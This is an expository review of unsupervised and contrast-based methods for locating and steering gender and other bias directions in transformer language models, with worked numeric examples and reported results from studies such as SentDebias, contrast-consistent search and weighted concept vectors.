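# Finding gender and other bias-related directions in transformer language models without labelled probes

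## What it means to locate bias without a labelled probe

A language model is a neural network that learns to assign probabilities to words from very large collections of human writing. Along with grammar and facts, it learns associations between words and groups of people. After a sentence about a nurse, for instance, it may give "she" a much higher probability than "he". To locate such a bias, researchers look for the numbers inside the model that carry information about gender (or race, or religion) and that shift its predictions. Their standard tool since about 2015 has been the labelled probe, a small classifier that learns from examples that people have marked with the correct answer. Other methods work without labels, using contrasts between texts, the model's output probabilities, patterns in its internal states, or the gradients that drive its training.

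### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, an ordered list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, describe a running vector at each token position, the residual stream, to which every layer adds two contributions. An attention module brings in information from other positions in the text. A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the vector at each position separately. Leaving out some rescaling steps,

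h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ(h_(ℓ−1)) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ),

where h_ℓ is the vector after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the sum of the first two terms. After the last layer the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

The vector for a given token at a given layer is an activation. In the smaller version of BERT, a much-studied model from 2018, it has 768 entries. The model computes activations afresh for each text, while its weights, the numbers inside the attention modules and MLPs, are set in training and then stay fixed. Each layer adds to what is already in the residual stream, so information that enters early can persist to the end even if no later layer uses it.

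Language models learn by one of two prediction tasks. *GRADIEND* (Drechsel and Herbold, 2025) uses the example sentence "Alice explained the vision as best ___ could". In masked language modelling, used to train BERT and its relatives, the model predicts the hidden word from the words on both sides, including "Alice" and "could". In causal language modelling, used to train GPT-2 and the Llama models, it predicts the next word from only the words to the left. In both cases, the information that makes "she" likely must pass from the position of "Alice" to the position of the prediction.

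The training error is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct word. If the correct word is "she" and it got 0.6, the error is about 0.51. The gradient has one entry per weight, which gives the rate at which the error would change if that weight changed slightly. If the entry is 0.2, raising the weight by 0.01 would raise the error by about 0.002, so a training step lowers the weight. The full gradient is therefore a list of adjustments that would make "she" more probable in this sentence. With "he" as the target, the same sentence yields a different list. Both lists can be used as data about the model without making the adjustments. However, they describe only small changes around the present weights, and Barez and colleagues warn that a large gradient can point to a component with little causal importance.

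### Directions and scores

A direction is a vector along which an attribute varies. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but this example uses two. Gender varies along the direction (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, with female contexts at the positive end. An activation's projection onto this direction is a single score, found by multiplying the matching entries and adding the products.

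| Activation | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 | 2.0 |
| (1.2, 1.6) | 0.6 × 1.2 + 0.8 × 1.6 | 2.0 |
| (−1, −0.5) | 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−0.5) | −1.0 |

The activations (2, 1) and (1.2, 1.6) get the same score because the difference between them is at right angles to the direction. The score does not depend on anything else they encode. The direction can also be used to change activations while the model runs, which is called steering. Subtracting twice the direction from (2, 1) removes only the gender component, leaving (0.8, −0.6), which has a score of zero. Adding the direction once to (2, 1) gives (2.6, 1.8), which has a score of 3.

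All of this assumes that the attribute lies along a straight line. Barez and colleagues call this assumption the linear representation hypothesis and judge it a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Simple linear classifiers recover many properties from activations, and adding single directions often changes behaviour as expected, which supports the hypothesis. However, there are several documented cases in which models represent things on curves or across interacting subspaces. Barez and colleagues add that a direction that works may be only one of several representations of the same concept, so a successful search seldom shows that the gender direction it found is the only one.

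Directions also exist in weight space. In a model with 100 million weights, such a direction has 100 million entries, and moving the weights along it permanently alters the model, whereas steering leaves the weights unchanged. Directions in activation space and weight space have different numbers of entries and can't be compared entry by entry, so a claim about "the direction of gender" means little unless it specifies the space.

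### What a labelled probe can establish

To build a labelled probe, a researcher collects texts, labels each one (as female or male, for example), runs the model on them and saves the activations from one layer. The researcher then trains a classifier to predict the label from the activation. The simplest kind, a linear probe, computes w·h + b, where h is the activation and w and b are learned, and predicts the class from the sign of the result. The vector w is the direction in activation space that best separates the classes. High accuracy on texts not used in training means that the attribute can be read from that layer's activations.

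Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviewed what probing results can support and found several difficulties. One is that the researcher has to choose a property in advance, which restricts the work to properties that somebody has annotated, often only in English, and that the researcher already thought relevant. A probe trained on female and male labels measures how well the two separate, but it would not show whether the model sorts occupations by some mixture of gender, pay and age.

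The other difficulty matters more for bias. The probe and the model learn separately, so the probe's accuracy doesn't show that the model's own predictions depend on the information the probe found. Belinkov describes an experiment he ran with Ravichander and Hovy in which probes could learn to read a linguistic property from a model's activations even though the property never varied in the model's training data and so could not help with the task. Hewitt and Liang tested the probes themselves by training them on random labels and measuring how much accuracy they reached by memorising. Linear probes did much worse on random labels than on real ones, as they should, while more complex probes often did nearly as well on both.

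Direct tests of whether models use the information that probes can read have given mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues used a probe for subject-verb agreement to alter activations, and the model got better at agreement, so it was using that information. Elazar and colleagues removed readable properties by repeatedly training linear classifiers and projecting out what they found. Removing highly readable properties did not reliably cause a large loss in performance. Even when removal causes no loss, the model may still use the property, because it may hold the same information elsewhere. *What do your logits know?* (2026) treats the distinction between availability and causal use as settled, and adds that the residual stream carries much information that never shows in the next-token prediction.

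A probe's accuracy can also depend heavily on the test text. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that linear bias probes achieved an AUC of 1.0 (perfect separation, where 0.5 is guessing) on counterfactual text, which researchers make by swapping one group marker for another. On realistic text, the AUC was 0.55 to 0.75. The lower end of that range is close to guessing, which is a reason to be cautious about any result that rests on templates alone.

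### Attribute, bias and harm

Three findings are often confused: that a model encodes the information that Alice is usually a woman's name, that it predicts "she" for a nurse, and that someone is harmed when an institution uses it. Gender, race and religion are attributes, meaning properties that a text states or implies. Bias here means a difference in a model's predictions that tracks an attribute when the context doesn't justify the difference. Predicting "she" after "the nurse" fits this definition because, unlike the name "Alice", the word "nurse" doesn't indicate gender.

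Linguists make a similar distinction. Stańczak (2023), in *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias*, separates three kinds of gender: lexical gender, which is part of the meaning of words such as "father" and "waitress"; social gender, which concerns roles and expectations; and grammatical gender, which makes the word for "stork" masculine in German and Polish. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, distinguish factual gender (woman, she) from stereotypical gender (nurse, she). They follow the literature in counting names as factual, but concede that a guess based on a name can be wrong about the person's gender.

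How far do the two go together inside a model? Limisiewicz, Mareček and Musil (2025), in *Dual Debiasing*, measured their separate pull on pronouns. They completed prompts such as "The salesperson laughed because" with many professions, took the probability of "he" minus that of "she", and fitted a line to it:

y = a_s·x_s + a_f·x_f + b.

Here x_s and x_f measure how male or female a profession is by stereotype and by meaning, each on a scale from −1 to 1. The stereotype coefficient a_s was 0.234 for Llama 2 7B and 0.262 for Llama 3 8B, and the factual coefficient a_f was 0.311 and 0.333. Stereotype therefore affected the pronoun about three quarters as strongly as meaning did. The weights were then edited with a method meant to remove the effect of stereotype and keep that of meaning, so that the model would still use "he" for a king but favour neither pronoun for a salesperson. In Llama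 3 8B, the stereotype coefficient fell by 47%, but the factual coefficient also fell, by 37%.

Veloso and Schütze found the same entanglement with a different method. They searched Llama-3.1-8B for circuits, small parts of the computation that suffice for a given task, and then ran each circuit on the other tasks. The circuit for completing "The nurse identifies as" with "female" fully reproduced the model's performance on "She identifies as". Switching off the neurons most relevant to the stereotype made the model much worse at getting factual gender right.

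Finding the attribute is not enough to show that one has found the bias. Overlapping components can carry different signals, and both studies relied on short template sentences in models of 7 to 13 billion parameters. The overlap does suggest that a change aimed at bias will probably affect factual gender too. To show that a direction separating Alice from Bob also captures bias, someone must show that nurses and engineers differ along it and that moving along it changes the pronoun the model gives them.

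The link between biased predictions and harm is weaker still. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) points out that an association can be available to a model without determining its answer, for instance when the prompt contains stronger legitimate evidence. It cites a comparison of hundreds of trained models that found no reliable correlation between bias scores taken from the model itself and bias in applications. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) provides some evidence the other way. Occupational biases in Llama 3 8B leaned towards the same gender in the plain model and under various styles of prompting, although they were usually smaller under prompting. Whether anyone loses a job because of biased predictions also depends on factors such as who uses the model to sort applications and what checks they have.

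### What "unsupervised" covers

The word "unsupervised" suggests a method that gets no human help. In work on bias that is rarely so, and the kinds of help differ a good deal:

- A label for every example. This is the labelled probe.
- Lists of gendered words or names. The researcher supplies "she", "her" and "Alice" on one side and "he", "his" and "Bob" on the other, and uses them to select texts or to score predictions.
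- Paired texts. Two versions of a sentence differ in the attribute and, ideally, in nothing else.
- No help until the end. The method breaks activations into thousands of components, and a person then looks through them and decides that one of them concerns gender.

Here, an unsupervised probe is one whose training objective contains no attribute label, though word lists or paired texts may still have shaped its data. Most methods that search for bias without a labelled probe rely on one or the other. For example, GRADIEND, which compresses prediction gradients into one number, draws its examples from names and word lists.

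This limits the benefit of working without labels. A researcher who builds pairs around "he" and "she" has already chosen the axis, much as a labeller would, so the result can't be an independent discovery that the model divides people by gender. A method that receives no help until the end avoids this problem, but it may never find the wanted feature, and the person who names the features may read too much into one. None of the kinds of help on the list shows whether the model uses the information that can be read from its activations. Testing that requires changing the activations or weights and checking whether the prediction changes accordingly.

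### Two genders

Most of this research treats gender as binary. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (2025), a review of ten years of work, counted 189 papers on bias, 151 of them on gender. Of those 151, 138 used only the binary, and 114 of the 138 named this as a limitation. In *Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025), the share using only the binary was about 68%, while 17% of studies covered non-binary identities and under 8% covered transgender ones. Earlier, *Toward Gender-Inclusive Coreference Resolution* (2019) found that 5.6% of 150 language-processing papers mentioning gender explicitly allowed for non-binary people.

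Part of the reason is that the available data often covers only two genders. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) compares model outputs with official US employment figures, which have only two gender categories, and acknowledges that it therefore measures nothing about non-binary people, neopronouns or gender-neutral identities. Widely used test sets often contain only the pronouns "he" and "she", as *ProText* (2026) notes. Drechsel and Herbold also treat gender as binary, and restrict race to Asian, Black and White and religion to Christian, Jewish and Muslim.

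A test that uses only "he" and "she" misses errors that affect some people more than others. Earlier work that *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) summarises found that models misgender transgender and non-binary people less often when their pronouns are "he" or "she", so such a test covers the easier cases. *Harms of Gender Exclusivity and Challenges in Non-Binary Representation in Language Technologies* (Dev, Monajatipoor and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed non-binary people about such systems, describes a cycle in which models and datasets leave them out and then reinforce their erasure. According to *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026), sociolinguists regard gender as graded and dependent on context.

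A score that runs from male to female can represent degrees, but it has only one midpoint. "They" used for a non-binary person, "they" used for a crowd and the word "table" may all score near zero, and they cannot be distinguished by the score alone.

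## Directions from contrasts between activations

The oldest way to find a gender direction without training a classifier is to subtract the vectors of two words or sentences that differ only in gender. What the vectors have in common cancels out, and the difference should be mostly gender. Single differences are noisy, so researchers combine many of them, but some ways of combining them remove the gender component.

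### Pairs of words

The method goes back to *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016), which used 300-dimensional word2vec vectors trained on Google News articles. Word2vec gives each word one fixed vector, whatever sentence it appears in. Arithmetic on these vectors solves analogies, since "man" minus "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". The same arithmetic produced the analogy in the paper's title.

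One pair alone is unreliable. "Man" is also an exclamation and a verb, as in "man the station", so "woman" minus "man" contains more than gender. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore used ten pairs, including she/he, woman/man, daughter/son and Mary/John, and combined them as follows:

1. Subtract one vector from the other in each pair and scale every difference to length 1.
2. Run principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most.
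3. Keep the first principal component as the gender direction.

The first component explained most of the variance in the ten differences. The variance in ten random vectors was spread much more evenly across components, so the pairs seem to share a direction.

They tested whether bias also lies along the gender direction by projecting occupations onto the simpler difference between "she" and "he". Homemaker, nurse and receptionist were at the "she" end, and maestro, skipper and protege were at the "he" end. The scores had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each occupation was, a moderate agreement.

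Another test shows that the difference does little to separate meaning from stereotype. Crowd workers listed words gendered by definition, such as "waitress", and by stereotype, such as "sewing". Bolukbasi and colleagues then assigned each word to "she" or "he", whichever was closer. The assignment was correct for 92% of the words gendered by definition and 89% of the stereotyped ones. Much simpler word vectors thus already had the entanglement of factual and stereotypical gender that Limisiewicz and colleagues and Veloso and Schütze measured in Llama models.

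### Pairs of sentences

A transformer's activation for "she" varies with the surrounding text, as it did in ELMo, a 2018 language model released shortly before BERT. *Evaluating the Underlying Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) sampled sentences containing gendered words, swapped each word for its counterpart, and subtracted the two ELMo vectors for that word. *Gender Bias in Contextualized Word Embeddings* (2019) also used PCA to find a low-dimensional gender subspace in ELMo, meaning a few directions rather than one. ELMo's training text mentioned male entities nearly three times as often as female ones.

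Liang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Debiasing Sentence Representations*, extended the idea to vectors for whole sentences, in a method called SentDebias. They assumed that one gender subspace exists across all sentences, so they wanted the examples to be as varied as possible. They took natural sentences from Wikipedia, film reviews, Reddit, the TV series *Friends* and opinion videos, and replaced words such as "he" with "she". For religion they used triples such as synagogue, church and mosque. They ran each version through BERT or ELMo, applied PCA to the resulting vectors and kept the first k components, v_1 to v_k. To debias a new sentence vector a, they subtracted its projection onto those components:

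â = a − Σ_j (a·v_j) v_j.

They measured the result with an association test, which checks, for instance, whether male names lie closer to career words and female names closer to family words. A score of zero means no difference. On this test, BERT's score went from 0.477 to −0.096. A copy of BERT that they had trained further to classify film reviews went from 0.036 to −0.109, which is further from zero. The procedure can apparently overshoot when there is little bias to remove.

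Removing a direction can also hide bias from a probe while leaving most of it in place. In *Is Probing All You Need?*, Levy, Goldman and Tsarfaty (2023) computed a gender direction in BERT from word-pair differences. They used it to tag 10,000 word vectors as feminine and 10,000 as masculine, leaving out explicitly gendered words. They then applied RLACE, which finds and removes the linear subspace from which a property can be read.

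| Measure | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe | 99.95% | 48.7% |
| Association with career and family words | 1.17 | 1.13 |
| Correlation between a word's bias and that of its neighbours | 0.638 | 0.601 |

The near-perfect accuracy before removal means little, because the tags came from a linear projection. The other two rows are more informative because they show that words with a similar bias still clustered together after the probe's accuracy had fallen to chance. Levy and colleagues attribute this to nonlinear bias. Later tests also suggest that gender is encoded in more than one direction.

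### Difference-in-means

A simpler way to combine examples is to average the activations of each group and subtract one average from the other. With n_F female texts and n_M male texts, and a(x) for the activation of text x,

d = μ_F − μ_M, where μ_F = (1/n_F) Σ a(x) over the female texts and μ_M = (1/n_M) Σ a(x) over the male texts.

In this invented example, the first entry of each activation depends on the pronoun. The second entry is positive when the pronoun fits the stereotype about the job.

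| Sentence | Activation | After subtracting the mean for its pronoun |
|---|---|---|
| She is a nurse | (3, 1) | (0, 1) |
| He is a nurse | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |
| She is an engineer | (3, −1) | (0, −1) |
| He is an engineer | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) |

The mean for "she" is (3, 0) and the mean for "he" is (−1, 0), so d = (4, 0). The stereotype entry cancels out in each mean because each pronoun matches the stereotype for one job and not the other.

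This method requires no training, but it does need a female or male label for every text, which the word list provides. Matched pairs of texts also help. If the female texts were mostly about nursing and the male texts mostly about engineering, d would include the difference between the two subjects. Even with matched pairs, the direction may work less well on realistic text, as happened with linear bias probes.

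PCA can give the same direction as difference-in-means or a different one, depending on how the data are centred. The pair differences in the table are (4, 2) for nurses and (4, −2) for engineers. PCA normally starts by subtracting the mean, which here is (4, 0), the gender direction. That would leave (0, 2) and (0, −2), so the first component would be the stereotype direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues' algorithm avoids this by centring each pair on its own midpoint. The four vectors become (2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, −1) and (−2, 1), which vary most along the gender entry, so the first component is the gender direction.

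This detail matters for SentDebias. Liang and colleagues' main formula subtracts from each sentence vector the mean of its own gender class, as in the table's last column. This removes the average gender difference, and in real sentences the largest variation left would probably come from topic. The subscript in their summary of the algorithm suggests centring on each pair instead. The two versions would give different directions, so anyone who reuses the method should check which one the code computes.

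In 2023, Zou and colleagues applied contrasts of this kind to the layers of large language models and called the approach representation engineering. Papers disagree on whether it is supervised. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) lists it among supervised methods, while *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) lists it among methods that need no ground-truth labels.

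### Contrast-consistent search

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe on pairs of contrasting texts without labels for which text in each pair is true. Burns, Ye and colleagues designed it in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) to find out whether a model internally represents a statement as true, even when its output is false. For each yes-no question, they wrote two texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" (x⁺) and "Are cats mammals? No" (x⁻), and saved the model's activation for each.

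The most obvious difference between the two is that one ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtracted the mean of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No". Truth survives this step because "Yes" is the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The probe then turns each normalised activation ã into a number between 0 and 1,

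p(x) = σ(θ·ã(x) + b),

where σ is the function that squeezes any number into that range, and training sets θ and b. Training minimises the sum of two losses, averaged over all pairs:

- Consistency: [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]². A statement and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1.
- Confidence: min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}². One of the two should be close to 0.

If the probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, the consistency loss is 0 and the confidence loss is 0.01. Giving 0.5 to both also makes the consistency loss 0, but the confidence loss is then 0.25. Neither formula contains the correct answer, so training uses no labels. However, the losses don't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues scored both possibilities and reported the higher accuracy, although they also describe a way to choose between them without labels by combining statements with "and" or "or".

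Across ten datasets and five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Asking the models directly, with a correction for their preference for certain answers, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on labelled data gave 83.7%. For one model, UnifiedQA, putting a string of absurd questions and answers before the prompt lowered the accuracy of its direct answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS rose slightly, from 82.1% to 83.8%.

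Burns and colleagues also tried plain PCA on the differences between normalised activations, which reached 70.1% accuracy. This was close to the 71.2% reached with the two losses, an early sign that the losses might contribute less than the pairs did. They compare the PCA variant to the word-pair method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, but note that their variant needs no labels.

### When the pair differs only in "he" and "she"

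A natural way to look for gender bias with CCS would be to replace "Yes" and "No" with "he" and "she", but no one seems to have published such an application to social bias. Burns and colleagues tested CCS on sentiment, topics, story endings, common sense and similar tasks. *Unsupervised Contrast-Consistent Ranking with Language Models* (Stoehr, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to rankings, such as countries by size and adjectives by strength, but none of its six datasets concerns bias either. We can still infer the probable result from how CCS works, though no experiment has confirmed it.

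"She" is always on one side of the pair and "he" on the other, so subtracting each side's mean in the normalisation step would remove the average difference between them, which is the difference-in-means direction the researcher was looking for. The last column of the nurse and engineer table shows the result. A probe that uses only the first entry gets 0 for every sentence and outputs 0.5 each time, for a loss of 0.25 per pair. With θ = (0, 3) and b = 0, the probe uses only the second entry. It outputs about 0.95 for "She is a nurse" and 0.05 for "He is a nurse", and the reverse for the engineer. The loss is then about 0.002, so training would strongly favour this probe.

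The trained probe would therefore indicate which version fits the stereotype. Averaged over each pair, its output would be high for nurses and low for engineers, so it would sort jobs by their stereotypical gender. This might be more useful for studying bias than the gender direction itself. However, the example has only two entries, and real activations contain many other features that differ between the two versions, with the higher value sometimes in one version and sometimes in the other. For example, one version may be the more common phrase, or the only one that agrees with a name earlier in the text. The strength of the gender signal also varies between sentences, and subtracting the mean doesn't remove that variation. The losses don't favour the stereotype over these alternatives.

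A researcher could keep gender in the data by randomly choosing which version goes on which side. The means of the two sides would then be nearly equal, and the probe could separate "she" from "he". But the word list already distinguishes these pronouns, and difference-in-means would give a similar direction with much less work.

### The most prominent feature wins

Farquhar and colleagues proved that this lack of preference extends to every yes-or-no property of the questions, however arbitrary. Both losses are zero for a probe that gives 1 to x⁺ and 0 to x⁻ when the property holds, and the reverse when it doesn't. A low loss is therefore no evidence that the probe has found truth or, by the same argument, a stereotype. The proof doesn't show that a linear probe can represent every such property or that training would find it.

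Their experiments showed that the problem occurs in practice. Using film reviews and Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, they added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS and PCA then classified the sentiment of the reviews with only 50% accuracy, the level of chance. PCA separated the prompts by the added word instead. So did many of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, and some did so perfectly. When the prompt included a made-up opinion from a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion instead of the sentiment of the review. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the probes may only have detected whether Alice's word matched the final one.

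CCS and PCA also agreed with each other more often than two independent methods of the same accuracy would. Laurito and colleagues offer an explanation. Let X and Y be the projections of the two normalised activations in a pair onto some direction. Both have a mean of zero, so the variance of their difference is

Var(X − Y) = E(X²) + E(Y²) − 2E(XY).

The first two terms grow as the projections get larger, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the variance when X and Y have opposite signs, which corresponds to consistency. A direction with high variance between the members of a pair therefore tends to have a low CCS loss, and PCA also finds directions with high variance.

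This leaves a puzzle, because "Banana" appears in both members of a pair and should cancel out. Laurito and colleagues suggest that models also represent combinations, such as "Banana" together with "positive", along directions of their own. These do differ within a pair, and normalising over the whole dataset removes only their average. Their remedy, cluster normalisation, works as follows:

1. Average the two activations in each pair, so that anything that takes opposite values in the two cancels out.
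2. Group the averages into clusters, which should separate the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.
3. Normalise each side separately within each cluster, then train the probe as before.

On Mistral-7B, accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews changed as follows:

| Distraction | Probe | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Labelled probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
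| Random words | PCA | 0.51 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Alice's opinion | CCS | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Alice's opinion | PCA | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.85 |

The remedy helped considerably when the distraction was random words, but hardly improved PCA when it was Alice's opinion. It also didn't really change how much the results depended on the prompt's wording. Laurito and colleagues generally found weaker distraction effects than Farquhar and colleagues had, and failed to reproduce one of the Farquhar group's experiments on three models.

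For pairs that differ in "he" and "she", cluster normalisation could make matters worse, though this is again an inference from the method. The average of a pair still contains the occupation, so the clusters might separate jobs stereotyped as female from jobs stereotyped as male. In the female-stereotyped cluster, every "she" sentence would fit the stereotype and every "he" sentence would go against it. Subtracting separate means for "she" and "he" within each cluster would then remove the stereotype along with gender. If the nurse sentences in the example formed their own cluster, both would become (0, 0).

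The papers in this exchange about CCS date from 2022 to 2024, tested models that are now old, and studied only truth. A prominent feature also doesn't necessarily affect the model's predictions. Some later methods address this by weighting each prompt by the model's output probabilities.

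## Directions weighted by the model's own predictions

In *Sensing and Steering Stereotypes*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2025) ask a chat model which gender a sentence conveys. They use the probabilities it gives to female and male words to set how much each sentence counts towards the gender direction, so no sentence needs a label. The final version, published in November 2025 as *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs*, also applies the method to race.

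### Scoring and sorting the prompts

Each prompt consists of an instruction, a sentence and the opening words of an answer. One instruction is "What is the gender mentioned in the following?", and the answer opens with "The gender mentioned is", so the next token should be a gender word. The disparity score of a prompt x is

s_x = P_x(female) − P_x(male).

P_x(female) is the combined probability of "female", "she", "her", "woman", "girl" and similar tokens, and P_x(male) is the same for their male counterparts. The score runs from −1 to 1. Prompts that score above 0.05 form the female group, those below −0.05 form the male group, and the rest are neutral.

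The sentences come from a dataset that other researchers produced with ChatGPT, using adjectives that people associate with one gender. Most of the sentences contained an explicitly gendered word, which Cyberey and colleagues replaced with a neutral one in half of the dataset. The dataset includes labels for the gender described, but the method doesn't use them. A sentence about a gentle colleague, with no pronoun, goes in the female group if the model's predictions lean female. The groups therefore reflect the model's predictions, which is useful for studying bias. However, the word lists and the question still determine the axis in advance.

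### From scores to a direction

For a given layer, let h_x be the activation at the last token of prompt x, and h_o the mean activation of the neutral prompts. The female vector is a weighted average of the female group's activations, measured from the neutral mean:

v_F = Σ s_x (h_x − h_o) / Σ s_x.

The male vector v_M uses the same formula for the male group. The male scores are all negative, but the minus signs above and below the line cancel. The candidate direction is the difference between the two vectors after scaling each to length 1:

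v = v_F/|v_F| − v_M/|v_M|.

In this invented example, the first entry of each activation carries gender and the second rises when a sentence describes someone's personality.

| Sentence | Disparity score | Activation | After subtracting the neutral mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| She is a gentle colleague | 0.9 | (6, 3) | (5, 2) |
| My colleague is gentle | 0.3 | (2, 7) | (1, 6) |
| My colleague is assertive | −0.6 | (−1, 2.5) | (−2, 1.5) |
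| My colleague is here | 0.01 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

1. The female vector is [0.9 × (5, 2) + 0.3 × (1, 6)] / 1.2 = (4, 3). Its length is 5, so scaling gives (0.8, 0.6).
2. The male group has only one prompt, so the male vector is (−2, 1.5). Its length is 2.5, so scaling gives (−0.8, 0.6).
3. The difference is v = (1.6, 0), which contains only gender.

Difference-in-means would give (3, 4) − (−2, 1.5) = (5, 2.5), which is partly about personality. Weighting without scaling would give (6, 1.5), which is better but still mixed. With scaling, the second entry cancels exactly in this example, but it wouldn't with real activations.

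Cyberey and colleagues say that the neutral prompts filter out signals unrelated to gender. According to the formula, this can happen only through the scaling, because h_o would otherwise drop out of v_F − v_M and the neutral prompts would have no effect. After scaling, a component that both groups share cancels if it makes up the same proportion of both vectors, as personality does here.

### Choosing a layer

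Every layer yields a candidate direction. Earlier work often chose among candidates by steering with each one and comparing the results. Cyberey and colleagues use a cheaper test on a separate set of prompts. They project each activation onto the candidate and check whether the sign of the projection matches the sign of the disparity score. The error for a layer is

RMSE = √[(1/n) Σ m_x s_x²],

where n is the number of prompts and m_x is 1 if the signs differ and 0 if they match. Suppose four prompts have scores of 0.8, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.9. If the candidate gets only the third one wrong, the error is √(0.01/4) = 0.05. If it gets only the fourth one wrong, the error is √(0.81/4) = 0.45. Mistakes on clearly gendered prompts therefore cost far more. The layer with the lowest error wins, but the 5% of layers closest to the output are not eligible.

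Separation improved towards the later layers in all eight models, for both this method and difference-in-means. The chosen layers lie roughly three quarters to nine tenths of the way through each model. In the three models with 40 layers, layer 37 was chosen, which is the last or second-to-last layer the rule allows. Cyberey and colleagues conclude that gender representations generalise in later layers, as other researchers have found for other high-level concepts.

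Separation may improve with depth because the activation comes from the token just before the gender word, where the late layers prepare the prediction of that word. The layer profile therefore shows where gender is easiest to read at this position, but the model could have registered the sentence's gender much earlier, at another token.

### Subtracting each input's own projection

The usual way to steer is to add the same multiple of a direction to every activation. For reducing bias this is crude, because a shift large enough for a strongly female-leaning input will overcorrect a mild one and make a male-leaning one worse. Cyberey and colleagues instead remove from each activation however much of the direction it contains:

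h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂ + λv̂,

where v̂ is v scaled to length 1. They do this at every token position but only in the chosen layer. Setting λ to 0 removes the gender component, a positive λ makes the input more female and a negative λ makes it more male. In the example, v̂ is (1, 0), so with λ = 0 the four activations become (0, 3), (0, 7), (0, 2.5) and (0, 1). With λ = 2, the first entry would be 2 in all of them.

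An earlier version of the paper used a different formula, h′ = h + λ(h·v̂)v̂. Setting λ = −1 in that formula removes the component along v̂, so the debiasing results are the same under both formulas. But a positive λ enlarges the existing component, so it would have pushed male-leaning inputs further towards male. The newer formula gives every input the same score on v̂, so it can steer inputs in a chosen direction.

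Steering also changes the neutral sentence, from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The method measures activations from the neutral mean when it builds the direction, but the steering formula measures them from the origin. An input that the model treats as neutral can therefore have a nonzero projection, which steering then removes. The size of this mismatch may vary by task.

### Results on held-out sentences

Cyberey and colleagues tested eight open chat and instruction models with 1.8 to 13 billion parameters. To build the direction for each model, they sampled 800 female prompts, 800 male prompts and at most 800 neutral prompts. They then steered the model on 1,600 prompts with new sentences and mostly new wordings of the question. Their bias score is the root mean square of the disparity scores, so it is zero only if the model favours neither gender on any prompt. In the table, r is the correlation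 between a prompt's projection and its disparity score before steering.

| Model | Bias score before | Difference-in-means: r | Difference-in-means: bias score after | Weighted: r | Weighted: bias score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.28 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.65 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.32 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.07 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0.08 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
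| Qwen-1.8B | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.14 | 0.88 | 0.14 |
| Qwen-7B | 0.51 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Granite-3.1-8B | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.97 | 0.24 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.37 |

The weighted method did better than difference-in-means in six of the eight models. On average, it lowered the bias score from 0.57 to 0.18, while difference-in-means lowered it to 0.28. The gap was largest in Llama-3.1-8B, where difference-in-means barely lowered the score. Difference-in-means did slightly better in Ministral-8B, and the two methods tied in Qwen-1.8B.

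In Qwen-7B, the difference-in-means direction worked poorly for prompts that the model treated as male. Some of these prompts had a female projection, so subtracting it would have moved them the wrong way. The threshold for sorting prompts mattered little. Cyberey and colleagues tried eight values from 0.01 to 0.3, and each model's bias score with the weighted method varied by less than 0.05.

It is less clear which part of the method causes the improvement, since the two directions differ in weighting and scaling and often come from different layers. In seven models the disparity scores cluster around −1, 0 and 1, so clearly gendered prompts all have nearly the same weight, and weighting mostly discounts the unclear ones. The scores of Qwen-1.8B form a single broad cluster, so its weights should vary more, but the weighted method had no advantage in that model. This hints that scaling may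 matter more than weighting, though the evidence comes from only one model.

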